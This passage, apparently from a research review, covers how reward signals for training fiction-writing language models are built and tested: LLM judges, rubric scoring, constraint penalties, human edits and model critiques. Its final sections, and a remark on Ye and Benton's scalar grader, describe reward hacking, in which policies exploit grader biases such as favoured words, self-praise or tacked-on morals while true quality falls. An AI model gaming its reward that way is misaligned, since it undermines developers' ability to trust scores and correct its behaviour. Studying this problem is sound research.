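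For prompted judges, which have no special training, reasoning seems to help less. In *Beyond Correctness*, reasoning models such as o3 had no advantage over ordinary ones. Two studies of judges that assess images and other media, *Multi-Crit* (2025) and *Omni-Reward* (2025), found that reasoning mainly helped weaker models and sometimes made stronger ones slightly worse. In *Multi-Crit*, reasoning also helped more with checkable reasoning problems than with open-ended generation. Fiction is open-ended, so asking a strong judge to think longer probably won't help much.

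The content of a judge's reasoning may matter more than whether it reasons at all. Fein and colleagues examined judges' explanations on LitBench and found that verdicts were more often right when the explanation discussed the plot. Most other features they examined made little difference.

*EnGRICH* trains the content of the reasoning directly. Li and colleagues had human critiques for 12,000 of their 60,000 training pairs, and from these a second model learned to list the key points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. During training, it marks each point as correctly covered, missing or misstated, and gives the critique a score of

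2m / (2m + u + 2e),

where m, u and e are the numbers of points in those three groups. A critique that covers three points, misses one and misstates one scores 6/9, or about 0.67. This score adds to the reward only if the verdict is right, so an eloquent case for the wrong story earns nothing.

On LitBench, this raised a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model from 67.0% to 69.6%, but DPO on the preference pairs, with no human critiques, reached 69.3%. The critiques improved more clearly. On general chatbot answers, GPT-5.5 compared the grader's critiques with human ones where the verdict was right. Without the reward for key points, 25.8% of these verdicts rested on a critique that missed or contradicted much of the human argument, compared with 17.1% with the reward. Such critiques do little direct harm while the policy receives only the verdict, but if a developer also trained the policy on the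 critiques, it would learn from bad arguments.

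## Scoring by separate criteria

A grader can praise a story's dialogue and fault its plot in a written analysis, but reducing the analysis to a verdict loses that distinction. A rubric preserves it in the scores, because the grader rates each quality separately. How much of this detail reaches the policy depends on how the training program uses the scores.

### From a list to a number

To compute a rubric reward, a developer first writes a list of criteria or has a model write one. A judge scores the story on each criterion, and the training program multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results:

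reward = Σ (weight × score), over all criteria.

Suppose a rubric scores originality, coherence and dialogue from 1 to 5, with equal weight. A startling but muddled story might score 5, 1 and 3, and a competent one 3, 3 and 3. Both total 9, so they get the same advantage in a GRPO group. There are 19 different sets of scores that add up to 9, and the policy gets the same reward for all of them.

Changing the weights breaks this tie but creates others. If originality counts double, the first story leads the second by 14 to 12, but it now ties with a story that scores 4, 3 and 3.

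Another option is to penalise unevenness. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tests its policies on a public benchmark by Lech Mazur that averages the square roots of the scores and then squares the result. With equal weights, this gives 2.74 for scores of 5, 1 and 3, and 3.00 for scores of 3, 3 and 3. The two stories no longer tie, but only because the formula favours even scores, and some readers would prefer the startling story.

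The separate scores are most useful before the program adds them up, when it can use them, for example, to reject a draft that fails one requirement or to train on one quality at a time. But if the judge's scores for different criteria rise and fall together, as Feuer and colleagues found, the separate scores contain little more information than the total.

### Requirements that come with the prompt

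The simplest source of criteria is the prompt. A user who asks for a 200-word ghost story written in the second person and ending with a question has set four criteria. WRL, the training method in *From Coarse to Fine*, makes its preference pairs by removing such requirements from prompts.

Because a model writes each text afresh, the two texts in a pair may differ in plot, length and style as well as in the intended way. The loss also contains no information about which requirement was missing, and the policy still receives a single number as its reward.

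*From Coarse to Fine* also introduces a test for graders, called WEval in the preprint and W²Bench in the conference abstract. DeepSeek-R1 writes one text for a prompt with five requirements, and four more for versions of the prompt with one, two, three and four requirements removed. The grader ranks the five texts by how well they follow the full prompt. WRL's 7-billion-parameter reward model had a rank correlation of 0.946 with the expected order, which means it ordered 97.3% of pairs correctly. Human annotators reached 0.957, a prompted 72-billion-parameter Qwen model 0.936, and the untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen 0.854.

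These figures are far higher than any grader's accuracy on LitBench because the task is different. People and models nearly always agree on which text follows more instructions. WRL's reward model also had the advantage of training on pairs made the same way as the test pairs.

The clearest test of WRL changes only the reward used to train Qwen2.5-7B. On WritingBench, where a language model scores texts against criteria written for each prompt, the trained model's score rose from 57.0 to 64.4 out of 100 with WRL's reward model. It reached 61.2 with a general-purpose reward model from the Skywork series and 62.1 with an untrained copy of Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. For literature and art, WRL raised the score from 53.0 to 59.0. Many of WritingBench's prompts specify a style, format or length, so the benchmark measures much of what the reward model was trained to reward, and the gain doesn't show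 that readers would enjoy the stories more.

### Making violations count

*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses separate graders for writing quality and for the prompt's constraints. A scalar reward model, trained on 200,000 human-labelled pairs, scores the quality. Qwen2.5-72B makes a checklist of the constraints, such as a word limit or a format, and passes a draft only if it meets all of them.

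The usual way to combine two such grades is to put both on a 0-to-1 scale and average them. Suppose four drafts score 9, 3, 3 and 2 out of 10 for quality, and only the second passes the check. Their averages are 0.45, 0.65, 0.15 and 0.10. The group mean is about 0.34, so the first draft gets a positive advantage even though it broke a constraint.

Liao and colleagues' method, RLMR, subtracts a penalty from every draft that fails and recalculates the penalty for each group. For n drafts, of which k fail, it is

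penalty = (n × v + n × γ − sum of all quality scores) / (n − k),

where v is the highest quality score among the failing drafts and γ is how far below the group mean that draft must end up. The formula allows for the fact that the penalty lowers the mean as well. In Liao and colleagues' example, three drafts score 8, 8 and 3, and the second fails. With γ set to 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4. The scores become 8, 4 and 3, with a mean of 5, so only the first draft has a positive advantage.

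The guarantee can have odd effects when most drafts fail. In the group of four, with γ at its usual 0.5, the penalty is 21 points. Training makes only the passing draft more likely, although its quality score was just 3. This may be right for an advertising slogan that has to fit a space, but the check also treats a story that runs five words over its limit the same as one that ignores the whole prompt. Liao and colleagues argue that meeting only some of the constraints is as bad as failing.

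With Qwen2.5-32B as the policy and Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, RLMR scored 7.93 out of 10 on WritingBench, compared with 7.13 for averaging the two grades. Much of this lead came from a filter that discards uninformative groups, such as those where every draft fails, and RLMR scored 7.34 without it. RLMR more clearly improved how well the policy followed instructions. Training on quality alone reduced the policy's accuracy on IFEval, a test of checkable instructions, from 83.4% to 80.4%, while RLMR without the filter raised it to 87.1%.

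People also compared the policies' texts on 200 prompts. RLMR's text won 45.5% of comparisons against the policy trained on quality alone and 33.5% against the averaging policy, with ties counted separately. The abstract reports a win rate of 72.75%, which is what 45.5% becomes if every other comparison counts as half a win. That calculation would be correct only if all the other comparisons were ties.

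### One rubric for every story

Most of what people want from a story isn't in the prompt, so *POLARIS* uses a rubric written by its developers. Gemini 3 Flash applies the same rubric to every story and supports its scores with evidence from the text. Six criteria cover strengths of the whole story, such as its narrative arc, characters and voice, and are worth up to 100 points. Ten cover faults that tend to occur in particular places, such as contradictions, stock phrases and over-explanation, and can cost up to 151 points. The judge can also add or subtract up to 8 points for anything the list omits:

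score = strengths − faults + bonus − extra penalty.

The developers took some criteria from narrative theory and others from comparisons of machine-written and human-written stories. The policy still receives a single reward based on the total score, so it can't use the judge's evidence to identify which sentence to change.

Subtracting points for faults also creates a bias toward short stories, because they have fewer sentences where the judge can find faults. *POLARIS* corrects for this by multiplying the reward by the square root of the ratio of the story's length to a target length. A story of half the target length therefore keeps about 71% of its reward.

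Training with the rubric raised Qwen3.5-9B's average score on that rubric from 18.5 to 49.7, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. The model also improved on benchmarks with other criteria, for example from 59.2 to 69.7 on EQ-Bench Creative, so it hadn't only learned to satisfy the rubric it was trained on.

The controlled experiment in *POLARIS* tests the effect of adding a human-written story to each group, not the effect of scoring by separate criteria. The score was 52.1 with the story and 49.7 without it. The difference was larger for requests of 8,000 to 12,000 words, at 44.1 versus 37.7. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the smaller difference could be luck. To test whether separate criteria helped, the developers would have needed to train another policy on one overall score from the same judge.

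Two annotators rated 60 texts without knowing which model wrote each one. They favoured the trained policy over the original model 67.5% of the time, counting ties as half a win, with a margin of error of about 12 points. They rated it about equal to a Qwen model three times its size.

### Adding criteria one at a time

Motwani and colleagues also use one rubric for every story, but they introduce its 13 criteria gradually. The first is whether the story follows the prompt. They add another every 100 training steps, moving through plot, character and tension to dialogue and style. Originality comes last, so that the policy doesn't learn to make stories more novel but less coherent.

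The judge is a frozen copy of the policy's starting model, Qwen3-4B. This design assumes that a model can recognise a better story than it usually writes. For each criterion in use, the judge compares every pair of drafts, and a draft's score is its share of wins. The newest criterion has a weight of one half, and the older ones share the other half equally. With eight drafts and all 13 criteria, each prompt requires 364 comparisons.

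Motwani and colleagues support separate comparisons with a theorem called criterion dilution. If a judge compares two stories overall and gives one criterion a weight of α, the verdict contains roughly α² times as much information about that criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone, unless either outcome is nearly certain. With 13 equally weighted criteria, this is about 1/169. However, the program adds up the shares of wins before it updates the policy, which mixes the criteria again. The curriculum reduces this mixing by giving one criterion half the weight.

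The pace of 100 steps comes from experiments with a single criterion. Policies trained on one criterion kept improving on it for 200 steps, but the overall quality of their stories peaked at around step 100 and then fell.

The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred each trained policy's stories to those of the untrained model, in percent, on two creative-writing benchmarks.

| How training scored the drafts | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 |
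| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole rubric, one score per draft | 57.5 | 61.1 |
| Whole rubric, drafts compared in pairs | 69.6 | 68.2 |
| Criteria added gradually, one score per draft | 55.7 | 61.4 |
| Criteria added gradually, drafts compared in pairs | 73.9 | 69.3 |
| The same, in three random orders | 73.9, 79.6, 81.0 | 51.4, 62.1, 72.1 |

Comparing drafts in pairs made the biggest difference. Gradually adding the criteria raised the pairwise results by only 4.3 and 1.1 points. A FictionBench result comes from 40 pairs of stories, each judged seven times, so a 4-point difference could easily be chance. On Mazur's benchmark, the pairwise policy did slightly better without this curriculum, scoring 82.0 compared with 80.9.

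The curriculum's lead is much larger in Elo ratings on Creative Writing v3, at 1577 to 1195. But the random order with the highest rating, 1638, beat the untrained model in only 51.4% of direct comparisons, so the two measures conflict even though GPT-5.2 judged both.

The results give little support for putting originality last. All three random orders did at least as well on FictionBench, although two did worse on Creative Writing v3. The order also affects how much each criterion counts over training. Across the 1,300 steps, following the prompt has an average weight of about 20%, while originality has less than 4%.

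Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the trained policy's story to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time, with moderate agreement (kappa of 0.55). This is stronger human evidence than the other rubric methods have, but it shows only that the full method improved the policy. The comparisons that test the curriculum itself all used model judges.

Motwani and colleagues also tried the method on health questions, where the criteria are easier to check. Training with gradually added criteria and one score per draft improved the policy by 13.4%, while pairwise comparison improved it by 14.6%. A judge can probably be fairly consistent in scoring whether an answer lists a drug's side effects, but emotional resonance is harder to score without another story for comparison.

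### Criteria written for each prompt

A fixed rubric has to apply the same weights to a joke and a saga. *CARMO* (2024), a method that writes new criteria for each query, models a rubric as a weighted sum of criteria and measures how far that sum is from true quality. Suppose half the prompts ask for jokes and half ask for sagas, and brevity improves the jokes as much as it harms the sagas. The best fixed weight for brevity is then zero, so the rubric predicts nothing about quality, while a rubric with a different weight for each prompt could be exactly right. *CARMO* presents its theorems as explanations of how fixed criteria can fail, not as proof that they do worse in practice.

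The grader in *UniCreative* reads the prompt, lists suitable criteria and then picks the better of two texts. The list might include atmosphere and a plot twist for a scary story, or warmth and brevity for a greeting card. The policy gets +2 if its draft beats another draft from the same group and −2 if it loses, so the reward doesn't indicate which criterion decided the comparison.

The reward also includes penalties for unsuitable length, for planning a short text, and for failing to plan a long one. The planning penalty is 5 points, more than the gap between winning and losing, so a long story that wins without a plan gets −3, less than the −2 for one that loses with a plan.

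*UniCreative*'s 8-billion-parameter grader scored 80.7% on LitBench, up from 68.8% before training. The paper describes these figures as agreement with other language models, but its baseline scores match the accuracies that Fein and colleagues measured against Reddit votes, so the figures probably measure agreement with those votes. The improvement reflects both the criteria and training on about 43,000 LitBench pairs. Fein and colleagues' best graders reached about 78% after training on those pairs without any criteria, so the criteria probably added a few points at most. *UniCreative*'s newer base model could also explain the difference.

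The policy trained with this grader improved from 73.7 to 80.8 on WritingBench's literature and art prompts, again with a language model as the judge. Its reward also included the planning and length penalties, so this gain can't be attributed to the criteria alone either.

### Before or after reading the draft

*Unbiased Principles, Robust Rewards* (2026) reports that a grader that writes its own criteria after reading a text tends to adjust them in the text's favour, a problem the paper calls principle drift. A policy can then learn to exploit this with showy or evasive text. The proposed grader, IP-GRM, writes its criteria from the prompt alone, and the training program reuses them for every draft in the GRPO group.

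Scores are easier to compare when every draft is graded on the same criteria. A grader that wrote new criteria for each draft might give one a 9 for suspense and another a 9 for lyrical prose, and GRPO would treat the two as equally good. Reusing criteria also saves computation, since eight drafts need only one list. The scoring can still be biased, because the grader reads the draft before deciding how well it meets each criterion. Having the same grader score the same stories twice, once with criteria written before reading them and once with criteria written after, would show the effect of timing alone.

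The grader in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) reads both texts before it writes the criteria, so it can include a quality that matters only for that pair. It names a winner or a tie on each criterion and then gives an overall preference. Training supervises the criteria and the verdict on each one, as well as the overall preference. In principle, this could discourage the grader from writing criteria that merely justify a choice it has already made.

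In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues use preference data to decide which criteria are good. They train a rubric writer together with a judge, and the rubric writer learns to produce criteria that help the judge pick the preferred text. These criteria might include qualities that readers respond to but would not think to list, although they can only be as good as the preference data.

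### Can a list describe what makes a story distinctive?

The main objection to rubrics is that they favour what is easy to put into words. Most people would agree that a story should be coherent, but the odd narrator or unexpected structure that makes one memorable is much harder to specify in advance. A policy could therefore learn to satisfy every criterion and still write forgettable stories.

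One obvious reply is to add distinctiveness to the list of criteria. *POLARIS* has a criterion for voice and style, and Motwani and colleagues have one for originality. Their annotators found the trained policy's stories more interesting and original than the untrained model's in 66.1% of pairs, so training with a rubric can produce stories that people find more original. But the comparison is only with a small model's ordinary output, and originality had little weight in the training.

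The annotators preferred the trained policy's stories overall in 70.5% of pairs, compared with 61.5% to 66.5% on the six specific questions. The questions may have missed something readers liked. The difference could also be a statistical effect, since an overall choice that combines several uncertain impressions can be more reliable than any one of them.

*POLARIS*, however, shows that adding a criterion may not have the effect readers want. It found that rewarding strengths such as voice led models to write purple prose, so it added a penalty for overwrought language. Human annotators still found the final policy's prose heavy, full of jargon and too insistent.

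This can happen even when the judge notices the fault. In one of the examples, a benchmark judge gave a story about a hacker on a first date 18 out of 20 for voice but only 7 out of 20 for avoiding overwrought language. The story still scored 65 out of 100 overall. The high mark for voice partly made up for the low mark for overwriting, although both marks were probably based on the same sentences.

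The problem may lie more with the judge than with the list of criteria. Chakrabarty and colleagues' experts applied 14 explicit tests, and their verdicts clearly separated New Yorker stories from early machine fiction. So a list can capture much of what makes fiction accomplished when experts apply it. Claude 3.5 agreed with the experts only weakly when it applied the same tests without a reference story or an instruction to analyse first. These results don't show whether even experts could use such a list for the harder task of finding the most distinctive of eight similar drafts.

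Writing criteria for each prompt only partly solves the problem, because a model that has seen only the prompt tends to list what such stories usually contain. If the list for a scary story includes a plot twist, a frightening story without one may lose to a more conventional story. When the criteria are fixed in advance, the grader can't adjust them to favor a draft, but it also can't add one for a strength it didn't expect. If it writes the criteria after reading the draft, it can do both. *POLARIS* compromises by adding a bonus for unlisted strengths, but this is worth at most 8 of the 108 points a story can earn.

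Human-written stories could supply qualities that no criterion names, since a policy that imitates them learns from every sentence. In *POLARIS*, however, the rubric still decides whether the policy should imitate the story. The human story's advantage is

a × (human story's reward − mean reward of the drafts) / standard deviation of the drafts' rewards,

where a rises to 0.4 early in training. If the human story scores below the drafts' average, the advantage is negative and training pushes the policy away from it. This should be rare for a small model, but GPT-5.4 gave its own stories an average of 72.4 on the rubric and the human ones 68.7. A policy that strong would often outscore the human stories, and the method could then teach it to write less like them.

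Liao and colleagues avoid having to describe distinctiveness at all. Their checklist covers only what a model can check, and a reward model trained on people's choices scores everything else. This seems the best answer to the objection, but it depends on that reward model, which can have any of the biases of a scalar grader. The method also penalises stories that break one of the prompt's rules to good effect, because the penalty puts any story that breaks a rule below the group's average, however good it is.

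## Feedback on particular passages: edits and written critiques

A professional editor marks the sentence that contains a cliché and usually suggests something better, while a rubric can give the whole story a low score for clichés without identifying where they are. To train on the editor's work, an algorithm has to convert it into a training signal for the policy, which can lose much of the detail.

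### What editors change in machine prose

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2024), in *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, hired 18 writers with formal training in creative writing to edit 1,057 paragraphs written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. The paragraphs averaged 205 words, and most were literary fiction. The writers could select any passage, rewrite or delete it, and label the fault. They made 8,035 edits, about eight per paragraph, and scored each paragraph from 1 to 10 before and after editing.

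The writers chose from seven labels drawn from an earlier exercise, in which eight writers described the faults in their own words. Awkward word choice accounted for 28% of the edits, poor sentence structure for 20%, unnecessary exposition for 18% and clichés for 17%. The rest dealt with purple prose, missing detail and inconsistent tenses. The mix of faults and the quality of the writing were similar for all three models.

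To check that editing helped, 12 of the writers ranked three versions of paragraphs they hadn't seen before. On average, the human-edited version ranked 1.50, the version edited by a language model 1.99, and the original 2.51. The language model had to find the weak passages and then rewrite them. Giving it the passages that human editors had marked did not improve its rank, so it was probably weaker at rewriting than at finding them. It was good at simplifying ornate prose but mostly failed to supply missing detail.

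### One sentence, four kinds of feedback

Suppose a policy's story includes this sentence: "When Ana found her father's coat still on its hook, a wave of grief washed over her, because she missed him."

| Feedback | Example | What the policy could learn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 6 out of 10 for the story | Whether this draft is better than the others |
| Criterion score | 2 out of 5 for avoiding clichés | That the draft has stock phrases, but not where |
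| Comment | "The wave of grief is a stock image, and the last clause explains what the coat already shows. Give her something to do." | Which words are weak, why, and roughly what to try |
| Edit | "When Ana found her father's coat still on its hook, she checked the pockets." | Which words to replace, and with what |

The edit is the most exact, but it doesn't include a reason, so a policy could learn from this one example to avoid stock images, to write shorter sentences or to have characters search pockets. The comment includes the reason, but the policy still has to find the new words, which is harder.

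Edits work well with DPO, which compares the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected texts. Each is a sum over tokens:

log P(text) = Σ log P(token | the prompt and the tokens before it).

If the text before the edit is the same in both versions, its terms cancel when DPO subtracts one sum from the other. In the example, the ten words up to "hook" cancel, and the training signal starts with the words that the editor changed. The unchanged text after the edit doesn't cancel exactly, because it now follows different words, but the difference should usually be small. Two independently written stories share so little text that almost nothing cancels, and GRPO with a single score would give the ten good words the same advantage as the cliché.

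### From edits to a reward model

In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) instead used edits to train a grader, the Writing Quality Reward Model (WQRM). They had 1,282 edited paragraphs by then and used 1,000 for training. Each paragraph provides four training examples. Two compare the original with the edited version, one in each order, and the edited version is always the right answer. The other two each give one version with the editor's score for it, adjusted because some editors scored more harshly than others.

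The best WQRM is a small model that learned from both kinds of example. It averaged 74.3% on five sets of writing pairs, compared with 64.3% for o3, the best of the prompted language models. But its accuracy varied greatly from set to set:

| Pairs | WQRM accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Paragraphs by well-known authors and machine imitations | 99.8% |
| New Yorker stories and machine stories on the same plots | 80.6% |
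| Machine paragraphs and their edited versions | 72.6% |
| Award-winning authors and students imitating them | 67.3% |
| Chatbot users' votes on creative writing | 51.0% |

The first set mostly tests whether a grader favours human prose. Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-generated text, scored 100% on it without any training in literary quality, while GPT-4o chose the human paragraph 7.5% of the time. WQRM averaged 67.9% on the other four sets.

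WQRM can also respond to changes within a paragraph. When Chakrabarty and colleagues applied an editor's changes one at a time, the median score rose by about 0.2 points with each. In principle, a developer could rescore a draft after every change to find out which ones helped. However, when two texts' scores differed by no more than 0.5 points, an individual expert preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time, compared with 80% for gaps above 3 points. The score change from a single edit is therefore not much better than chance at predicting whether an expert would prefer the edited version.

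WQRM was more useful for choosing among complete revisions. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on the human edits to list the weak passages in a draft and rewrite them. The models produced 20 revisions of each of 100 drafts, and WQRM picked the one it scored highest. Nine professional writers gave WQRM's choice an average rank of 1.58 (1 is best), a random revision 2.09 and the first draft 2.26. Most of the improvement came from the selection, since a random revision ranked only slightly better than the draft. The study did not use WQRM's scores to train a policy, which would have exploited the grader's faults far more.

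### Why the reward model failed on whole stories

On StoryRMB, WQRM scored 24.0%, no better than the 25% expected from guessing. *StoryAlign* sorts the benchmark's items by the quality that most separates the best story from the others. WQRM scored 31.1% where that quality was fluency but 16.6% where it was coherence, which is clearly worse than guessing. A likely explanation is that the editors whose work it was trained on changed phrases and sentences within a single paragraph, so both versions usually described much the same events. WQRM could learn to prefer the edited version without learning anything about whether a plot makes sense.

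The benchmark's labels may explain some of the failure, because many of them reflect the preferences of language models, and WQRM had learned to give lower scores to those models' writing habits. In other items the right answer is a story by a Reddit user, so WQRM's preference for human prose should have helped. It may have helped less than it did with the paragraphs, which were by authors such as Alice Munro, because amateurs on Reddit probably write some of the same clichés and awkward phrases that the editors removed.

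WQRM's 80.6% on New Yorker plots, where the texts have 1,500 to 3,000 words, is weak evidence that it can judge whole stories. The score amounts to 58 of 72 pairs, and half of the pairs include a New Yorker story. If WQRM got all 36 of those right, it got 22 of the 36 machine-only pairs right, which could easily be luck. A developer could score a long story one paragraph at a time and average the results, which would at least give WQRM texts of a familiar length. This would still miss contradictions between paragraphs, such as a character who dies early in the story and is alive later.

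### Turning comments into a reward

A comment can cover the whole story, including its plot. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) tested whether detailed comments could reduce the expert feedback needed for training. Their policy, Qwen3-8B, wrote stories of about 1,000 words from short topic suggestions. The "expert" was Claude Opus 4.1, which critiqued each story and then scored it from 0 to 100.

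Having the expert score every draft raised the policy's average score by 39 points but required more than 100,000 expert critiques. Ye and Benton therefore trained a second copy of Qwen3-8B to do most of the grading. In their most effective method, this grader first learns to reproduce the expert's critiques and scores, one token at a time. The policy then trains with GRPO on the grader's scores. After several hundred steps, the expert critiques a new batch of the policy's stories, the grader trains on those critiques too, and the policy's training continues. Without these updates, the grader might misjudge later stories, because the policy's writing changes during training.

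The table shows how much of the 39-point improvement each method achieved.

| How the grader learned | Reduction in expert critiques | Share of the improvement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training, same instructions as the expert | Expert only checked progress | 8% |
| A rubric based on the critiques | 50 times fewer | Up to 35% |
| Fine-tuning on a few thousand critiques | Up to 20 times fewer | About 80% |
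| Fine-tuning on tens of thousands of critiques | 3 times fewer | 100% |

The comments seem to have been more useful than the scores. With the same amount of data, a grader trained on the comments alone did as well as one trained on both comments and scores. A scalar reward model trained only on the scores did much worse. The policy learned to exploit that model's faults within 200 steps, and did so again after every update.

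This comparison changes two things at once, though. The scalar model outputs a score directly, while the other graders write an analysis first, and that alone might make them harder to exploit. Training a grader to write its own analysis, with only the expert's scores to learn from, would separate the two explanations. Ye and Benton also ran each method only once or twice.

The policy receives only the grader's score for the whole story, so a remark about Ana's wave of grief can improve the grader but doesn't direct the policy to that phrase. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) argues for training a model on the critiques themselves, so that its first attempt improves. In fiction, a policy could revise its draft using a comment and then learn to write the revised version from the start. This would preserve more of the comment's detail, but the policy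 would also learn any mistakes the comment contained.

The savings are in Claude's time rather than a human expert's. Using 20 times fewer critiques still requires about 7,500, which would take an expert 1,250 hours at ten minutes each. Claude also judged the results, so the 100% means that the policy did as well by Claude's judgment as it would have with Claude grading every draft. No human readers took part, so the result doesn't show that readers would like the stories.

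### Training the critic

An expert's comments have to be right, whether the expert is a person or a model. One way to test this is to give the expert a story with a known fault. In *Help Me Write a Story*, Rashkin, Clark and colleagues (2025) damaged each of 326 very short stories in three ways: swapping two neighbouring sentences, deleting a sentence, or translating the story into German and back ten times. In one story, where a family on holiday asks a stranger to take their photograph, the translations changed "They obliged" to "You hesitated".

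Eight language models then gave feedback on the damaged and original stories, with instructions to call a story perfect if it had no problems. Of the stories GPT-4 called perfect, 40% were undamaged, compared with 52% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and the 25% expected from guessing at random. Human raters found the models' comments specific and mostly correct, but the comments often missed the biggest problem. The raters also agreed much less about whether a comment had found the biggest problem than about whether it was specific.

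Stahl, Ziegenbein and Wachsmuth (2026), in *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning*, used these human ratings to train better critics. They built three small reward models, each for one quality of a comment:

- Priority: does it address the story's most serious problem?
- Specificity: does it apply to this story and not to others?
- Actionability: would following it improve the story?

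The critic writes eight sets of comments on each story, and reward models score each set for specificity, actionability and priority. The average of the three scores is the reward used to train the critic with GRPO, so training needs no example critiques from expert editors. However, the scores' correlation with human ratings was 0.87 for specificity, 0.65 for actionability and only 0.54 for priority. Specificity is probably easier to grade because a specific comment can be recognised from its names and quotations, while identifying a story's worst problem requires understanding the story.

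Five people with writing or editing experience rated 600 sets of comments on a scale from 1 to 5. Training Gemma 2 9B with all three rewards raised the constructiveness rating of its comments from 3.55 to 3.69. Training it with the actionability reward alone raised that rating to 4.01. It also led to a higher priority rating than training with all three, 4.45 compared with 4.24, so the priority reward may have added more noise than guidance. Gemini 2.5 Flash, without special training, scored 3.19 for constructiveness.

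The damaged stories give a less favourable picture. Three language models compared the comments of 14 systems, and a lower average rank is better.

| Critic | Original stories | Damaged stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma before training | 2.90 | 5.61 |
| Gemma with all three rewards | 2.86 | 5.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.92 | 4.39 |

Gemma already had a large lead on the original stories before the training, which hardly changed either rank. Gemini did better where the stories had a known fault. Stahl and colleagues suggest that Gemini handles obvious flaws well but struggles with subtler ones in human writing. That may be true, but nobody knows what the biggest problem in an undamaged story is, so a critic's success there depends on the judges' opinion. A stricter test would check whether each comment on a damaged story identified the sentence that had been moved or removed.

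None of the three rewards directly checks whether a comment is true. In one story, a couple keep a stray dog after advertising for its owner without success. A prompted model generated the comment that it was unclear why they would post the advertisement if they decided to keep the dog. This comment is specific to the story but wrong. Human raters gave one of the two lowest marks to 7.5% of the trained critic's comments and 14.6% of the original Gemma's. These marks were for overall quality, so they don't show how many comments were factually wrong.

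Stahl and colleagues built their critic for human authors and did not use it to train a story-writing policy. An author can ignore a bad comment about the dog, but a policy that learns from its revisions would add an unnecessary explanation and might learn to do the same in other stories.

### The price and taste of an editor

Human editing avoids many of these mistakes but is expensive. The writers in *Can AI writing be salvaged?* took about three hours to edit 25 paragraphs and received $100, or $4 a paragraph. At that rate, editing a 3,000-word story would take nearly two hours and cost about $60, not including any work on its plot. Chakrabarty and colleagues got a useful reward model for paragraphs from only 1,000 edited examples. Edits may therefore be worth the price for sentence-level faults, but there is no comparable evidence for whole stories.

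Detailed feedback also contains more of the editor's taste. Ye and Benton's instructions describe a critic who dislikes clichés, overwrought prose and explicit philosophical musings. A policy trained on this critic's judgments would probably learn to avoid a philosophical narrator, whom some readers might love. For a later version of WQRM, Chakrabarty and colleagues gave a score of 10 to every added paragraph by five award-winning authors and 7.5 to those by published students. The retrained model gave award-winning authors a median of 8.9 and language models between 4.8 and 6.6, but the gap partly reflects the scores the researchers chose.

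Even trained editors differ. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' earlier study, three writers edited the same 50 paragraphs. One averaged 9.4 edits and the other two about six. The overlap between the passages they marked was 0.57, where 1 means they marked exactly the same text, and it fell to 0.23 when the label also had to match.

One paragraph contained the phrase "the numbers glaring back at me like an unsolvable riddle". Two of the writers called this a cliché and the third called it unnecessary exposition. The first had the numbers just stare back, the second had them barrel over one another towards a great height, and the third deleted the phrase. A developer can average the three editors' scores but not their rewrites. A policy trained on all three edits would learn to avoid the riddle simile, but would have three conflicting examples of what to write instead.

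## What happens when a model is trained against a biased grader

However a developer collects feedback on stories, the policy usually receives it as a score from a model grader, and training then raises that score over hundreds of steps. In Wang and colleagues' formula, the score is the sum of true quality, bias and noise. Noise averages out over many drafts, so the policy can raise its average score only by writing better or by writing more of what the grader overvalues. The training algorithm doesn't distinguish between the two. Wang and colleagues call it reward hacking when the average bias rises while the average true quality stays the same or falls.

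### Why training finds the bias

Suppose a grader gives 0.5 points too many to any story that ends with a moral, while readers think the moral makes a story 0.2 points worse. A moral then raises the score by 0.3. If a share p of the policy's drafts end with one, those drafts score 0.3 × (1 − p) above the average and the others score 0.3 × p below it. In a simple model where one parameter sets the odds of a moral, and leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the push towards morals is

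0.3 × p × (1 − p).

When 1% of drafts end with a moral, the push is about 0.003. At 50% it is 0.075, or 25 times as strong, so the habit can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. Once every draft ends with a moral, the average score has risen by 0.3 and the average quality has fallen by 0.2. The habit then stays, because the push is zero when no draft without a moral is left for comparison.

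Quality is usually harder to raise than a feature the grader happens to favor. A policy can add a moral by changing a story's last sentence, but improving the plot takes many changes that work together. GRPO can only reinforce what already appears in some of the drafts.

Baldo and colleagues' training run with LitBench's reward model follows this pattern. By the end, nearly every story contained the word "galactic". The reward model's score kept rising, but the policy's score on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, where another language model grades the stories, peaked at 58.9 and had dropped to 54.8 by step 200. The habits also spread to the reasoning that the policy writes before each story, even though the reward model never scores that reasoning. The share of these reasoning texts that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% at the start of training to 59% at the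 end.

### Planting a bias on purpose

Nobody can observe a story's true quality directly, so it is hard to tell when hacking begins. Wang and colleagues got around this by planting known biases. One judge scored each answer against a rubric. A second judge checked only for a chosen feature, which added 0.5 to the answer's score. The features were certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular layout. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on general instructions and on medical questions, using the combined score as the reward and separate runs for each feature. They recorded the two parts of the score separately to see which was rising.

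A biased grader can damage a model's writing even when it isn't used to grade writing. Neither of Wang and colleagues' training sets was about fiction, but they also tested the policies on WritingBench. The untrained model scored 4.5. After training on general instructions, it scored 4.4 without a planted bias and between 3.9 and 4.0 in the three runs where it learned to exploit one. The medical runs are less clear, because training without a planted bias already lowered the score to 4.1. The biases towards certain words and blessings lowered it by only another 0.1, but the bias towards self-praise lowered it to 3.3.

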